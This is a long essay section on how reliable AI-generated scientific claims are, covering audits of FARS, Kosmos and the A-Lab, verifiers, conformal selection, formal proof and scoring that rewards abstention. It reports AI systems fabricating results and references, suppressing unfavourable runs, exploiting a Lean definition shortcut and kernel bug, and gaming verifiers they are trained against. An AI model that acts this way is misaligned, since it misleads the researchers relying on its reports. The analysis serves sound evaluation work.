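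The $100 fee at IJCAI-ECAI is close to the $105 penalty that discouraged hopeless claims in the earlier example, but authors pay it whether their paper is good or bad, while the penalty applied only to wrong claims. A well-funded laboratory can easily afford to submit ten weak papers, while a student with two good ones may hesitate. The fee could therefore reduce submissions without improving the average paper. Refunding it for every paper that reviewers judged competent, including those they rejected, would put more of the cost on careless authors, as Stenberg's refundable fee would have done for bug reports.

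## False positives in automated science and what they cost

Journals rarely learn what share of the papers they receive are correct. Developers of AI research systems can find this out more easily for their systems' results, because they can keep all of the output and ask specialists to check it. Several have done this and published their findings.

### 166 papers and the records behind them

One of the largest audits covers FARS, a system from the company Analemma that does machine-learning research without human help. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe giving the system nine starting topics and running it for 417 hours. It chose hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers, at an average cost of $1,120 each.

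Analemma then recruited volunteer reviewers, mostly doctoral students, who had all reviewed papers before. They wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They scored each paper from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance, and were instructed not to penalise short papers or well-tested negative results. They also had to compare each paper's claims with the code, logs and raw data behind it.

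The average paper scored 3.2, and no reviewer gave any paper more than 6. The table gives the papers' precision by three standards.

| What counts as success | Papers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer recorded an integrity violation | 101 of 140 | 72% |
| Average score of 6 | 16 of 140 | 11% |
| Average score of 6, among papers with two or three reviews | 2 of 95 | 2% |

The 2 percent figure is harsh because no score was above 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. The 11 percent figure is probably generous because 14 of the 16 papers had only one reviewer. The 72 percent are papers that nobody caught misreporting their own work, and they may still be wrong. Reviewers can also miss misreporting. One paper that Tang and colleagues present as representative scored 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about its integrity.

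Reviewers complained of fabricated or untraceable results in 21 of the 282 reviews, invented methods or comparisons in 22, and invented references in 16. They complained of weak experiments far more often, in 93 percent of reviews. They often wanted more datasets, and some papers did not support even their one central claim. Presentation scored higher than soundness or contribution, so good writing was again a poor guide to quality.

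Reviewers recorded violations in 44 percent of the reviews that gave a score of 0, but in only 2 percent of those that gave a 6. An expert who quickly sets aside the weakest papers might therefore avoid most of the fabrications. But part of this pattern arises because reviewers give low scores when they discover invented results. Someone who reads only the paper, without the code and logs, may not find it so weak.

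### Why conclusions fail more often than calculations

Kosmos, a system built by Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset and a research question. In an average run it performs 166 data analyses and reads 1,500 papers, then writes reports that cite code or a publication for every statement. For *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had relied on, so they had to repeat the analyses or search the literature themselves. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

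| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85% |
| Finding from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Synthesis, saying what the results mean | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79% |

Most readers want a report for its syntheses, but these were the least reliable statements. With only 19 of them, their true precision could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent, but it is probably lower than for the other statements because a synthesis inherits errors from the findings it combines. If a synthesis depends on two analyses and one published finding, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 60 percent of the time, and the reasoning that connects them can also be wrong.

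Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noticed that it made claims that were too strong. In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and matched an unpublished human analysis almost exactly. It then tried to rule out that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch instead of recycling old ones. But the data included only the amount of each chemical present, which can't show how fast the brain was making it.

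A typical Kosmos report contains three or four "discovery narratives" of about 25 claims each. At a precision of 79 percent, each narrative would have about five wrong claims, and the reader would not know which.

AI systems have since become extremely good at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of $2.33. Each problem had a definite answer that known techniques could reach, and somebody else had already decided what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues have found current agents much worse at choosing interesting questions, or at switching to a more tractable one when the first is too hard, though they stress that this is only an impression. If they are right, the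 gap between calculating and interpreting may now be wider than it was for Kosmos.

### When the grader is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked these with the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, all of these answers turned out to be right. If this happened with four problems, the first marking would have put Astra's precision at 90 percent instead of 98. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that experts who re-graded physics benchmarks found broken evaluations.

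As systems improve, a disagreement with an expert becomes weaker evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose an expert's solutions are right 94 percent of the time, and the system's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. If the system is right half the time, it will be right in only about 6 percent of their disagreements. If it is right 98 percent of the time, it will be right in about three-quarters of them, so the expert should recheck their own work before rejecting the answer.

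In a test like this one, grading errors mostly make the system look worse than it is, because two wrong calculations rarely give the same number. Checks of broader claims can also make a system look better than it is, because a scientist who shares its mistaken assumption may repeat its analysis, get the same result and confirm a false claim.

### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix and heat powders. Its own software then checks whether each attempt succeeded by comparing the product's X-ray pattern with the pattern expected for the target compound. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a result that made headlines.

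Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to re-analyse the data. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found errors in 35 of the 36 syntheses the paper had classed as full successes, and concluded that none of the materials was new. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly. In 24, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and the data gave no evidence of order. Five of the supposedly new materials were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

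Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024). The formal correction came in January 2026 (Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive.

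The A-Lab's precision was therefore 90 percent if success means making the intended compound, and zero if it means making a material new to science. The 90 percent figure comes from the A-Lab team's own re-analysis, which other scientists reviewed. It counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. This definition explains much, but not all, of the team's disagreement with Leeman and colleagues, who also thought that many of the samples were mixtures of known compounds. The A-Lab's software now sends ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert.

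### Drug candidates that reached the laboratory

Biologists have tested some AI hypotheses. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses a group of AI agents to propose, debate and rank hypotheses. In a study published in Nature in May 2026, it looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* reports that experts received the 30 highest-ranked proposals and chose five for laboratory tests. Three of the five drugs were active against the cancer, according to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026).

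That is a precision of 60 percent, but with only five tests the true figure could be from about 23 to 88 percent. The 60 percent also reflects both Co-Scientist's proposals and the experts' choice of which to test. If the experts chose well, a smaller share of the 25 proposals they passed over would probably have worked, but the study can't show how many.

An earlier study, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), directly compared Co-Scientist with a scientist. Co-Scientist suggested three types of drug target for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from stem cells. The scientist, one of the study's authors, chose two other targets from the literature, and neither worked. This is encouraging, though one scientist's two choices are a very small sample.

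In both studies, "right" means that a drug worked on cells in a laboratory. Guan and colleagues note that many treatments for liver scarring have looked promising at this stage and then failed in patients. A clinical trial costs far more than a laboratory test, so a company deciding whether to start one needs to know what fraction of the proposed drugs would work in patients.

### What a wrong lead costs

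AI has greatly reduced the time and money needed to generate hypotheses, but has only somewhat reduced what is needed to test them in the laboratory. AACR reports that the developers of Robin, a FutureHouse system that searches for treatments, estimated that it cut the work of preparing an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two, but the experiment still had to be run. In materials science, Dairaghi describes an AI screen that used only $2.50 of electricity for each compound it identified. Google's 2023 list of predicted crystals has 2.2 million entries. At a rate of 57 targets in 17 days, the A-Lab would need about 1,800 years to try them all. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question these systems raise for policymakers and science funders.

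The cost of a wrong lead depends mostly on how soon someone notices the error. Suppose a laboratory wants to build on the main conclusion of a Kosmos narrative. Mitchener and colleagues report that each narrative rests on eight or nine agent runs. They assume that an expert works 174 hours a month and needs two hours for one data analysis, so repeating the runs takes about 17 hours if all of them are analyses. The table values this time at $1,000 per eight-hour day, as in the earlier examples, and excludes materials.

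| When the laboratory discovers the mistake | Working time spent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| While repeating the analyses, before starting a project | 17 hours | $2,100 |
| One month into a project by one researcher | 174 hours | $21,800 |
| At the end of a six-month project | 1,044 hours | $130,500 |

If 42 percent of such conclusions are wrong, as in the audit, starting a six-month project on each one without checking it would waste an average of about $55,000 per conclusion. Repeating the analyses first would pay for itself if it exposed just one in 26 of the wrong conclusions. If the researcher would notice the mistake after a month, the check would have to expose about one in four of them. The check would probably still be worthwhile, but not if most of the errors were in the data, because repeating the analysis would reproduce them.

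Laboratory tests also use materials and time. Guan and colleagues grew their miniature livers for 13 days before adding any drugs, then took measurements as late as day 31. A wrong suggestion could therefore take a month to rule out. But the team tested 25 drugs with the same system, so each failure probably added little to the total time and materials. Wrong leads use much less of both when a laboratory can test them in batches than when each needs its own project.

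In machine learning, checking work can cost about as much as producing it. FARS cost about $186,000 to run. If each of its 282 reviews took five hours, the median in the Publons survey of peer reviewers, they took 176 working days in total, worth $176,000. Five hours may be too low, since the reviewers also had to examine code and logs. Even so, the two costs would still be much closer than in First Proof, where a proof cost a few dollars to produce and took more than a day to check.

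Mistakes do the most harm when other people build on them before anyone notices. More than two years passed between the A-Lab paper and its correction. Dairaghi explains that successful syntheses in materials science also go back into the databases that train the next prediction models. A misidentified compound could therefore make later predictions worse. Errors can also spread within a single run. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, a weaker model, GLM 5.3, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. This was the main reason it solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without it (26).

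### How testing more hypotheses lowers precision

An automated system can produce many false positives even if it runs every test correctly. Scientists commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. At that threshold, a sound test will still find an effect in 5 percent of the cases where none exists. Kosmos does an average of 166 analyses per run. If a system ran one such test in each of 166 analyses and none of the effects were real, it would still report about eight false positives.

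Running more tests lowers precision only if the extra hypotheses are less likely to be true than the first ones, which they usually are. A scientist with time for ten tests picks the ten best ideas, while an automated system can go on to test the next 990. Suppose each of the ten best has a 30 percent chance of being true, each of the others has a 1 percent chance, and a test detects 80 percent of real effects.

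| What is tested | Real effects found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten best hypotheses | 2.4 | 0.35 | 87% |
| All 1,000 | 10.3 | 49 | 17% |
| All 1,000, with a stricter threshold | 1.4 | 0.05 | 97% |
| All 1,000, then the positive results again on new data | 8.3 | 2.5 | 77% |

Testing everything finds four times as many real effects, but an expert would have to pick them out from 49 false ones. The stricter threshold in the table is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual 5 percent by the number of tests, giving 0.005 percent for 1,000 tests. This removes almost all the false positives, but also so many real effects that the system finds fewer than the scientist who tested only ten ideas. Mitchener and colleagues used the correction when they checked one of Kosmos's findings, about a protein that may protect the heart from scarring.

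Repeating the positive tests on new data works much better in this example. It takes about 60 more tests and keeps most of the real effects. Mitchener and colleagues did something similar for a Kosmos finding about ageing brain cells and saw the same pattern, though weaker, in another research group's data. But new data can be expensive to collect, and the second test won't reveal a flaw that both datasets share.

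CodeScientist, an earlier system, ran hundreds of experiments in code and returned 19 candidate discoveries, but only 6 passed validation, according to Tang and colleagues. Some of the 13 failures may have been chance findings, and others may have come from mistakes in the code or reasoning.

A system can also test one hypothesis in many ways and report only the version that worked. Ten independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. Reviewers of FARS papers looked for faults in experimental design, and Tang and colleagues give suppressing unfavourable runs as an example. A reader who sees only the successful analysis can't correct for the others without knowing how many there were. Human researchers may not remember every analysis they abandoned, but an automated system can log them all and publish the number with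 its claim.

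## Machine filters that screen claims before a person sees them

If an automated system publishes how many analyses it abandoned, readers can discount its chance findings, but they still have to read every claim. A verifier can reduce that reading by rejecting wrong claims first, though it will also reject some right ones. It raises precision only if it passes a larger share of the right claims than of the wrong ones.

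To measure how much a verifier helps, divide the share of right claims it passes by the share of wrong claims it passes. If it passes 95 percent of right claims and 38 percent of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that a claim is right by 2.5. In a batch where 5 percent of claims are right, this raises the odds from 1:19 to about 1:7.6, so about 12 percent of the claims that pass are right. An expert then reads fewer than half as many claims for each right one, but most of them are still wrong.

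### Proposing errors, then confirming them

The simplest verifier is a language model that reads a solution and labels it right or wrong. Running the model many times and rejecting solutions that get enough "reject" votes works better, but extra votes soon stop helping because a model that misses an error once will often miss it again. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, while allowing at most 5 percent false rejections, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from 41 to 40 percent on one benchmark and stayed at 36 percent on another.

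Their own verifier, OSVerify, relies on the idea that judging one specific accusation is easier than searching a whole proof for something wrong. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again unless it is too small to divide. Counting the whole solution and the two halves, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. The model looks for errors in each piece. It also sees the problem and the full solution, which makes it less likely to report a gap that another page fills.
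3. A *validator*, which can be the same model with different instructions, examines each proposed error separately. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify repeats this judgement 16 times.
4. The proposed error with the most "serious" votes sets the solution's score. OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold, so one confirmed error is enough.

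Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on problems with known solutions, but hid those solutions from the verifier. They chose fairly weak models to imitate research problems that a model can't solve itself. Putnam100 contains 108 solutions to problems from a North American university competition, and FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to the 20 problems from First Proof's first two rounds. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, at a false-rejection rate of at most 5 percent. The reviews per right claim come from the formula in the decision theory section, with a base rate of 5 percent.

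| Verifier | Putnam100: wrong solutions rejected | Reviews per right claim | FirstProof-Eval: wrong solutions rejected | Reviews per right claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Repeated voting | 38% | 13.3 | 36% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 70% | 6.9 | 58% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 90% | 3.1 | 62% | 8.5 |

OSVerify passed 52 percent fewer wrong solutions than voting did on Putnam100 and 34 percent fewer on FirstProof-Eval. Training the validator increased these reductions to 83 and 41 percent. The training used 1,687 proposed errors and rewarded the validator for correctly judging whether an error was serious.

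Training helped much more on the competition problems, perhaps because most of the training examples came from other Putnam solutions. Putnam100 may also be too easy, because all its right solutions are official ones and AI models wrote all the wrong ones, so a verifier could do well partly by noticing how a solution is written. The FirstProof-Eval results are therefore a better guide to research claims.

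### How firm the 5 percent limit is

The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they measured performance on. Someone using OSVerify on new claims would have to set the threshold in advance. There were also few correct solutions for measuring false rejections. FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5 percent limit allows only one false rejection, and a verifier that wrongly rejects one of the 35 could have an actual false-rejection rate of up to about 15 percent.

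They also ran a fairer test, in which they set the threshold using 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions in Putnam100, or 78 percent, and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected nothing. This is good evidence that OSVerify's advantage is real, at least when the new problems resemble those used to set the threshold. Setting a threshold for open problems is harder because few correct solutions are available to use.

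The labels can be wrong too. In a third benchmark, Hard2Verify, expert annotators had marked 42 solutions as entirely correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined them and found that five were invalid. A verifier that correctly rejected those five would have been given a false-rejection rate of at least 12 percent.

### Mistakes in all eleven papers

Nie and colleagues then used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in every one, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers survived revision.

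The precision of this small group was therefore zero if a paper counts as right only when its first posted version has no such mistakes, and 100 percent if only its main conclusion has to hold. Even eleven correct conclusions out of eleven are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent. The result also suggests that OpenAI's papers contain many more repairable mistakes than the few readers found in the first days after the October release.

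A filter that discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have thrown away 11 correct main results. OSVerify tries to avoid this by separating serious errors from minor ones, but a long paper can contain a lemma with a serious error that its authors can repair. For such papers, a list of mistakes and their locations is more useful than a verdict, because the sender can fix the mistakes before an expert starts reading. In an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, OSVerify found a mistake that human review and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

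### A shortlist with a limited share of wrong claims

OSVerify limits the share of correct claims that it screens out. An expert with little time may prefer a limit on the share of wrong claims among those they receive. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) provides such a limit with a method now called *conformal selection*. The method needs a score that tends to be higher for correct claims, such as a verifier's score, and a set of claims that experts have already checked.

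Suppose experts have checked 99 past claims from a system and now receive 20 new ones. They want a shortlist in which, on average, at most 20 percent of the claims are wrong. For each new claim, they count the wrong past claims that scored higher, add 1, and divide by 100. The result, called the claim's *p-value*, is small if few wrong past claims scored higher. They then rank the new claims by score, highest first, and give each rank a limit equal to 20 percent times the rank, divided by 20, the number of new claims.

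| Rank of new claim | Wrong past claims that scored higher | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 7 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 to 20 | 13 or more | 0.14 or more | 0.08 to 0.20 | No |

The shortlist runs down to the lowest-ranked claim that is within its limit, which here is the sixth. Five of the 99 past claims were wrong and scored higher than the sixth new claim, so a batch of 20 should contain about one wrong claim with a score that high. That would make about one in six shortlisted claims wrong, which is within the target.

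The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, although the shortlist may then be very short or empty. It requires the past and new claims to be *exchangeable*, roughly like random draws from the same pool. Changing the model, moving to harder problems, or checking only the most promising past claims breaks this assumption. The limit applies to the average over many batches, so any one shortlist can be worse.

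A shortlist can have a good average and still include weak claims at the bottom, as with IceCube's bronze alerts. Those claims may fall below an expert's break-even precision, so an expert who wants every check to be worthwhile should also look at the scores within the shortlist.

Jin and Candès show why ordinary confidence levels are not enough. They picked every molecule that a standard method labelled active at 90 percent confidence, from a set in which only 3 percent were active against an HIV target. About 80 percent of these picks were wrong. The method was correct for 90 percent of molecules overall, matching its confidence level, but its errors were concentrated among the few labelled active. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent still left more than 35 percent of the picks wrong.

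Scientific claims often depend on one another, so a filter that checks each one separately may keep a conclusion after discarding a step it needs. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) adapts a related conformal method to chains of reasoning. With a target of 90 percent correct claims, the adapted method kept 80 percent of what the model generated, compared with 65 percent for methods that ignored the dependencies between claims. But no such method can repair bad evidence. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that AI-written code may accidentally train a model on its test data, which produces impressive p-values that no later correction can fix.

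### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof is a much stronger filter, because a formal proof can be safe to accept even from someone trying to cheat. For their test on Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which checks each submission against a trusted copy of the formal statement. It accepts a submission only if the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator also runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, since a submission may have switched off some checks the first time. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which Comparator runs a submission's code.

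That trust is occasionally misplaced. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another user traced the problem three days later and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs they fixed around that time could also have let a false proof past Comparator unless people ran a second, independently written checker. People found several of these bugs using AI, so AI is also helping to make the kernel safer.

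A more common problem is a formal statement that doesn't match what its author meant, as nearly happened with the Riemann hypothesis. If no whole number has a certain property, Lean's standard function for finding the smallest such number returns 0, so a careless translation can lead to proofs about a number that doesn't exist. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, though the AI hadn't really proved them.

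People therefore have to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that reviewers can spend the time they save on judging whether the result matters. They should also check the definitions behind the statement and look for conditions that nothing can satisfy, since any conclusion follows from those.

### When the written proof is a different proof

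AI companies often publish a proof in ordinary prose alongside a Lean version, but Lean checks only the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the prose proof can be wrong even when Lean accepts the translation. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial with a false proof, which factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for the argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

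Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper's own lemmas still need ordinary refereeing.

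This matters little to an expert who needs only the answer, but anyone who plans to reuse a lemma from the paper should check whether Lean proved that lemma or only a similar statement.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Some texts define an object that may not exist, and deciding whether it does can be harder than the *halting problem* (predicting whether any given program will ever stop). The proof rules out a perfect translator but gives little indication of how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers. A translator could also leave doubtful passages for a person to decide.

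### Where formal proof does not reach

Requiring a formal proof would remove almost all wrong mathematical claims, but also many correct ones. In OpenAI's October release, it would have held back about 216 of the 372 results, most of which are probably correct.

Some areas of mathematics are harder to formalise than others. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a problem qualifies only if somebody can state it using the definitions in Mathlib or short additions to them. A model may also find a correct argument but run out of time or money because Mathlib lacks a standard theorem the argument uses. Rebuilding that theorem can take more work than the new proof. This problem should shrink as Mathlib grows and models get better at writing Lean.

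Outside mathematics, formal proof can check reasoning but not empirical facts. It can show that a program meets its specification or that a conclusion follows from a physical model, but not that a drug killed the cancer cells or that a laboratory labelled its samples correctly. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes similar limits in other tools. A statistics program can calculate a result correctly but can't check whether its data and test are the ones the paper describes, and a simulation can accurately solve the wrong model.

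### Checking a paper by running its code

Automated checkers for whole papers were very inaccurate at first but have improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested whether models could find known errors in scientific papers. The best model found 21 percent of the errors, and 6 percent of the errors it reported were real. Across eight runs, models rarely found the same error twice.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that looks for evidence before judging a paper's claims. It lists each claim, compares claims of novelty with earlier work, and repeats derivations. For important experimental claims, it runs the authors' code if it can. It may repair a missing file path or a software conflict, but it may not change the experiment. A run counts only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. The system labels each claim "supported",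 "flawed", "unverified", or "questioned", which means the authors might be able to explain the problem.

On 300 papers, FactReview labelled as supported 78 percent of the claims that annotators considered supported and 7 percent of those they considered flawed or questionable. Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, labelled 82 and 15 percent as supported with the same instructions and budget. At these rates, in a batch of 30 sound claims and 70 faulty ones, 83 percent of the claims that FactReview labelled as supported would be sound, compared with 70 percent for Codex. The comparison may slightly favour FactReview because annotators started from a list of claims that its software had extracted, although they corrected the list.

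The bigger gain may be in checking time. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper with FactReview's reports and 5.6 without them, and the reports cut their time by 74 percent. If this held for other papers, it would reduce both the checking time and the break-even precision to about a quarter. Some of the time saved may come from reviewers accepting the reports without checking them, as people do with reliable alarms. FactReview links each judgement to a passage, a publication or a log, but reviewers may not check these sources.

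### Which results still need a person

Eigner and colleagues propose a way to decide which claims a person should look at. Several tools, such as Lean and a program for symbolic calculation, test each claim separately, and an AI system then states in plain words what each test checked. A claim goes to a person if the tools' results differ, if the description doesn't match the original claim, or if the claim has two meanings and only one might be true.

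One example is the claim that a certain function has a maximum of 0.37. The true maximum is about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one when the system tested both, but only the author can say which was intended.

They also suggest changing one condition of a claim and running the test again. If the test still passes although the condition should matter, the first pass probably didn't check the claim properly. These ideas are sensible, but Eigner and colleagues ran only the tool checks, on two claims, so nobody knows yet how much expert time the full procedure would save. They also acknowledge that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the selection rule will treat it as needing no attention.

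### Do verifiers share the generator's blind spots?

The main objection to machine filters is that the verifier may have been trained on much the same data as the system that made the claims, and so may make the same mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each pass 20 percent of wrong claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent of wrong claims get past both, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 20 percent do.

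There is good evidence that models share mistakes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who could not find one accurately translated statement among the supposed successes in one of the books. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three incorrect statements survived several rounds of review by the AI working on them. The AI kept failing to prove them and rewriting its approach until a person found counterexamples.

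Tests can also share the mistakes of the system that wrote them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built software to check other programs' results. The agents' own tests all passed in every round, but four of six independent reviews found serious faults. One reviewer constructed an input that made the software certify a false result.

Despite this objection, models can catch some of each other's errors. OSVerify found mistakes in OpenAI's preprints that the company's internal models had missed. In the benchmark tests, a fairly weak model caught many more errors when it searched a solution one piece at a time than when it voted on the whole solution. Some missed errors therefore come from how a model searches, and a better procedure can prevent them. Others occur because the model has learned something wrong, such as the meaning of a term, and a person or a very different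 tool is more likely to catch those.

### Optimising against the filter

A filter can also become less reliable because the generator adapts to it, even without training. Suppose a verifier passes 10 percent of wrong proofs, and a system that can't solve a problem keeps trying until one attempt passes. If the verifier's mistakes on different attempts are unrelated, there is an 88 percent chance that a wrong proof will pass within twenty attempts. Aletheia revises its answers in response to its own verifier, and this may help explain why more than two-thirds of the answers the verifier passed in the Erdős sweep were fundamentally flawed.

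Rewarding a model for passing a verifier makes the problem worse, because the model learns to produce both right claims and wrong ones that the verifier tends to miss. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward, even in formal mathematics. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people have bet on whether such training will lead models to exploit flaws in Lean itself.

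Formal proof is still the hardest filter to game if a person sets the statement to be proved. A serious bug in the proof checker's kernel usually lets somebody prove a contradiction, which is clear evidence of a fault that developers can then fix for everybody. When a language model accepts a certain kind of false argument, there is no equally clear evidence of the fault, and its developers may not know how to correct it.

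Developers can reduce the risk by using one verifier only on finished claims, and never in training or the search for answers. This verifier should preferably be a different model or use a different method. Developers also need to measure its performance again whenever the generator changes, because the old rates were measured on the old generator's mistakes.

Experts can check a small random sample of the claims a verifier passes to estimate its precision, and another of the claims it rejects to estimate how many correct claims it loses. If experts weight the two groups properly, the combined samples can also supply the past verdicts that conformal selection needs.

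## Training models to abstain and to state their confidence

A verifier can only screen claims after a model makes them. Developers can also train the model to withhold claims that are probably wrong, or to give each claim an honest probability, but most of the tests they use to compare models have discouraged both.

### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

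Developers also use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

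Grading is only one cause of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict text will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this training. Later training can teach it to abstain instead, but not if the grading counts every abstention as a failure.

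### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model must be before it answers. Call this required confidence *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

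This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so the model gains by answering only when it is more than *t* confident.

When *t* is 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70 percent chance loses 0.2. The table shows how the penalty grows with *t*.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 95% confidence |
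|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

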